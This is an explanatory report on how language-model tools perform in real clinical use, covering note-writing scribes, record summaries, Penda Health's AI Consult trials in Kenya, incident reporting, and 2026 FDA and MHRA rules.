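Hospitals and clinics now use language models to write notes, summarise records and comment on clinicians' plans. Studies of these tools in use include the real patients and busy staff that benchmarks and simulations leave out. But researchers rarely know the right answer in every case, and often can't tell what staff would have done without the tool.

### Notes and record summaries

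Published hallucination rates for AI-generated medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on the tools that produce them. It also cites a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risk to patients.

Asgari and colleagues reported the lowest rate, using transcripts of mock consultations. They ran 18 versions of their note-writing software on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

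| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Number that were major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations. The hallucination and omission rates understate this difference because transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as notes.

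Small changes to the software had large effects on the number of errors. A revised prompt, which told the model to record drug allergies and important negative findings, cut major hallucinations in 25 notes from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten. Another version, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. The 1.47% rate averages good and bad versions, so a hospital would need the rate for the exact product it plans to buy.

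Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. Their software averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note. The counts come from different studies, so they don't show that the software is better. But because people also make errors, the software's notes should be compared with notes written by people rather than with an error-free note.

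A tool used in hospitals had a much higher rate. Bodanki and colleagues studied a program that summarises patients' records in a seven-hospital health system. The program comes from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

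The detector had agreed with physicians on about 97% of 295 statements from five other summaries. If that level of agreement held throughout, the true rate would be between about 8.7%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, and about 14.8%, if every disagreement was a missed hallucination. Both figures rely on agreement measured on only five summaries, and the rate does not account for the severity of the hallucinations.

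The gap between 1.47% and 11.79% has several possible causes. A hospital record is far longer than one conversation, has many authors and may contradict itself. The checking methods also differed, since doctors judged whole sentences in Asgari's study and a program judged smaller statements in Bodanki's.

The Epic tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available. This figure doesn't show how much useful information was left out, because hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, and the detector couldn't measure omissions. In 385 cases where the tool produced a second summary, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

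In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. Given seven flagged statements per summary, their comfort is more worrying than the other clinicians' reluctance, although Yesil Science presents the figure as a sign of distrust.

A pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries found less serious problems. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians used AI-written text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges. Among 100 summaries with detailed safety feedback, the most common problems were missing information (25%) and factual mistakes (20%), while made-up content was rare (2%). Physicians rated 88 of these summaries as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm. With no severe case in 100, the true rate of likely severe harm could still be as high as 3%. The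 100 summaries may also be unrepresentative if physicians chose which ones to comment on.

TechTarget, apparently describing the same pilot, reports that physicians saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly a third believed they saved more than 15 minutes. Physicians' burnout scores were lower after the pilot than before it, but a quieter period on the wards could explain some of the drop.

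NYU Langone Health in New York compared AI drafts with physicians' own drafts for 100 general medicine admissions. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI drafts, but senior doctors reviewing the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Light editing is therefore poor evidence that a draft was accurate.

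Rare errors can also go unnoticed in hospitals' own quality scores. Duke University's health innovation institute reports that a tool had written discharge notes about patients' social needs for 13,491 hospital stays (DIHI, 2026). Clinicians gave the notes average scores above 4.75 out of 5. An average of 4.75 is possible even if 1% of the notes, or about 135 at Duke, receive the lowest score.

Scribes that work from audio may also mishear the conversation, a source of error that Asgari's transcripts excluded. Researchers can know exactly what people said in mock consultations, like those in the study by Fox and colleagues, but after a live visit they can know this only if someone kept the recording. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises hospitals to ask suppliers how long they keep the audio, the transcript and the final output. It also warns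 that scribes may work less well for people with some accents or speech disorders, so an average error rate may not apply to every patient.

### Errors that go unnoticed

Much of the evidence about errors in daily use depends on staff noticing them. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals, including 56 who regularly used generative AI for clinical documents. These 56 said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of them (64%) had encountered at least one clinically relevant error.

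More users probably received such an error than reported one, because people can't report mistakes they didn't notice. Users who trusted the output more also checked less of it, so they may have missed more errors.

Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared AI-drafted replies with real ones. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). A tool can therefore fail to save time even if its users catch every mistake.

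### Advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has one of the best-documented decision support tools, AI Consult. It sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Most of the network's patients are treated by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship.

In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Penda's own quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe responses. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases is about one in 3,000, so the two teams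 probably applied different standards.

Hallucinations appeared in 50 consultations (3.4%) and were less common than harmful advice. Many were misreadings of local shorthand. In one, the model read "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another hallucination, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. At least 65 of the 115 harmful responses must have contained no hallucination, since only 50 consultations had one. The most common faults in harmful responses were suggesting unsuitable drugs (54 cases) and omitting an important possible diagnosis (37 cases).

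Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully or partly in 67 of the 115 cases. The tool reduced risk in only about a fifth of the consultations where the clinician's original notes posed a risk. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice. Still, the figures don't support assuming that clinicians will keep the good suggestions and discard the bad ones.

### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

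Penda then rebuilt AI Consult to check every visit in the background. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow bell offered optional advice, and a red alert had to be acknowledged before the clinician could continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this version in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

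A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The main comparison covered March and April 2025. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
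| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool's users made fewer errors of every type, but the raters still found treatment errors in about half of those users' visits. The raters agreed only modestly with one another (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

The physicians rated written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation of the same care. The physicians also found fewer unsuitable prescriptions, which longer notes are less likely to explain.

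Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on patients' recovery. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received unsuitable drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only suitable ones.

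In the first month of the study, Penda adjusted the tool's prompts and alert thresholds and made it faster. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved. Treatment errors fell by 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and by 12.7% in the main period. The software and the coaching improved at about the same time, so comparing the two periods can't separate their effects. OpenAI lists the capable model first among its reasons for the success, but both periods used GPT-4o, so a change of model doesn't explain the difference between them.

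OpenAI funded the study, employed seven of its 18 authors, selected the physician raters, and helped analyse and report the results. The random assignment and blinded ratings protect against some kinds of bias, but a trial with less company involvement was still needed.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for AI Consult, but had no role in the study's design, analysis or reporting. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

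The main outcome was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result slightly favoured AI Consult, but was consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

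The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a small improvement. It recorded 33 deaths and hospital admissions. Reviewers attributed none of them to the tool, but 33 is too few to rule out rare harm. Researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in these outcomes.

As in the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote better records, and reviewers were more likely to consider their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

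Better records may therefore have failed to bring a clear benefit for patients partly because clinicians didn't use good advice. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial offered no new incentives to use the tool. Another possible reason is that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Clinicians in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned, which would make the groups more alike.

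### Two deaths and twelve safety reports

Penda also collects safety reports, in which any staff member can describe harm or a near miss. During the 2025 study, staff filed five reports about patients in the group without AI Consult and seven about patients in the group with it. Each group had one death.

The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. AI Consult was running silently for these clinicians and produced several red alerts that they couldn't see. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The tool recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The infant died early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

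The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative, such as when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy.

Incident reports help explain how an error happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often errors occur. Penda's staff filed 12 reports for almost 40,000 visits, while the physician panel found treatment errors in about half of the visits it sampled. Most of those errors probably did no lasting harm. Even so, a hospital with few incident reports can't conclude that its tool makes few mistakes.

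### Public chatbots

Public chatbots are harder to study in use than a tool inside a clinic's record system. Penda can review a clinician's notes and call the patient afterwards, while a chatbot company has the conversation but usually not the examination, the test results or any later diagnosis. Experts can rate whether an answer was sound, but their ratings don't show whether the person described the right symptoms or followed the advice. Failures at those two steps were the main problems in the experiment by Bean and colleagues.

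Chatbots also reach patients through their clinicians. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 89% of the regular users worked with ChatGPT, and their most common task was writing referral or discharge letters. A chatbot that the hospital has not tested can then introduce a mistake into the permanent record. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it.

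### Conditions that regulators set

The American and English rules of 2026 depend mainly on what a tool does and whether a professional can check its output. In the United States, a 2016 law excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it now interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), one criterion is that health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's existing policies still apply to software for patients or caregivers that meets the definition of a device.

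The new guidance allows more products to reach the market without FDA review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). The FDA commissioner said the guidance would promote innovation in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the text doesn't specifically mention AI and that the agency issued it without seeking public comment.

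The criterion about independent review is better suited to catching wrong recommendations than missing ones. A doctor who can see the guideline behind a recommended dose may notice that the software has misquoted it. But in one of the Kenyan consultations, the model failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. When a model leaves out a recommendation like this, it gives no basis for the doctor to review.

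England has relaxed its position on some AI scribes. NHS England had earlier said that a product that used generative AI to summarise a conversation would probably count as a medical device. In July 2026, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, confirmed in new guidance that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as devices. Products that support diagnosis or treatment, or take clinical actions automatically, are still regulated. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) informed hospitals of the change.

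The letter makes users responsible for reviewing and approving any output before anyone relies on it in patient care. Hospitals must also train staff, consider automation bias, explain how to report incidents, and check whether an update has given a product new functions. The earlier guidance recommends regular audits of the notes and monitoring data that the hospital gathers independently of the manufacturer. It limits pilots to four months and bars suppliers from using them to avoid the rules.

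Under these conditions, catching errors depends largely on the reviewer, but in simulations many doctors sent faulty drafts unedited. Audits are a stronger safeguard because auditors can find errors the original user missed. They work best when the auditor compares the note with a recording or transcript.

### Uses that hospitals have narrowed

Hospitals in Taiwan stopped using a model for one task because of hallucinations. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system that prepares notes for nurses at the change of shift. During development and testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that did not appear in the patient's record. The developers instructed the model not to add any values and required a nurse to check and confirm every note, but they still considered the risk unacceptable.

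The system now copies vital signs directly from the record, without using the model. The developers kept the model for picking out important findings from radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable. They lost little by no longer using it for vital signs, because ordinary software can display a temperature without any risk of hallucination. There is no such simple replacement for the model in summarising long reports, so a hospital may reasonably accept some errors there that it would not accept in a list of vital signs.

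Penda redesigned its tool because clinicians had used the first version in only about half of consultations and had often ignored its correct advice. The second version interrupted clinicians only for the most serious concerns and left every decision to them. Penda also relaxed the alerts about incomplete patient histories, because too many warnings would have led clinicians to ignore them all. This made the tool easier to use, but it meant accepting that some real omissions would no longer trigger a red alert.
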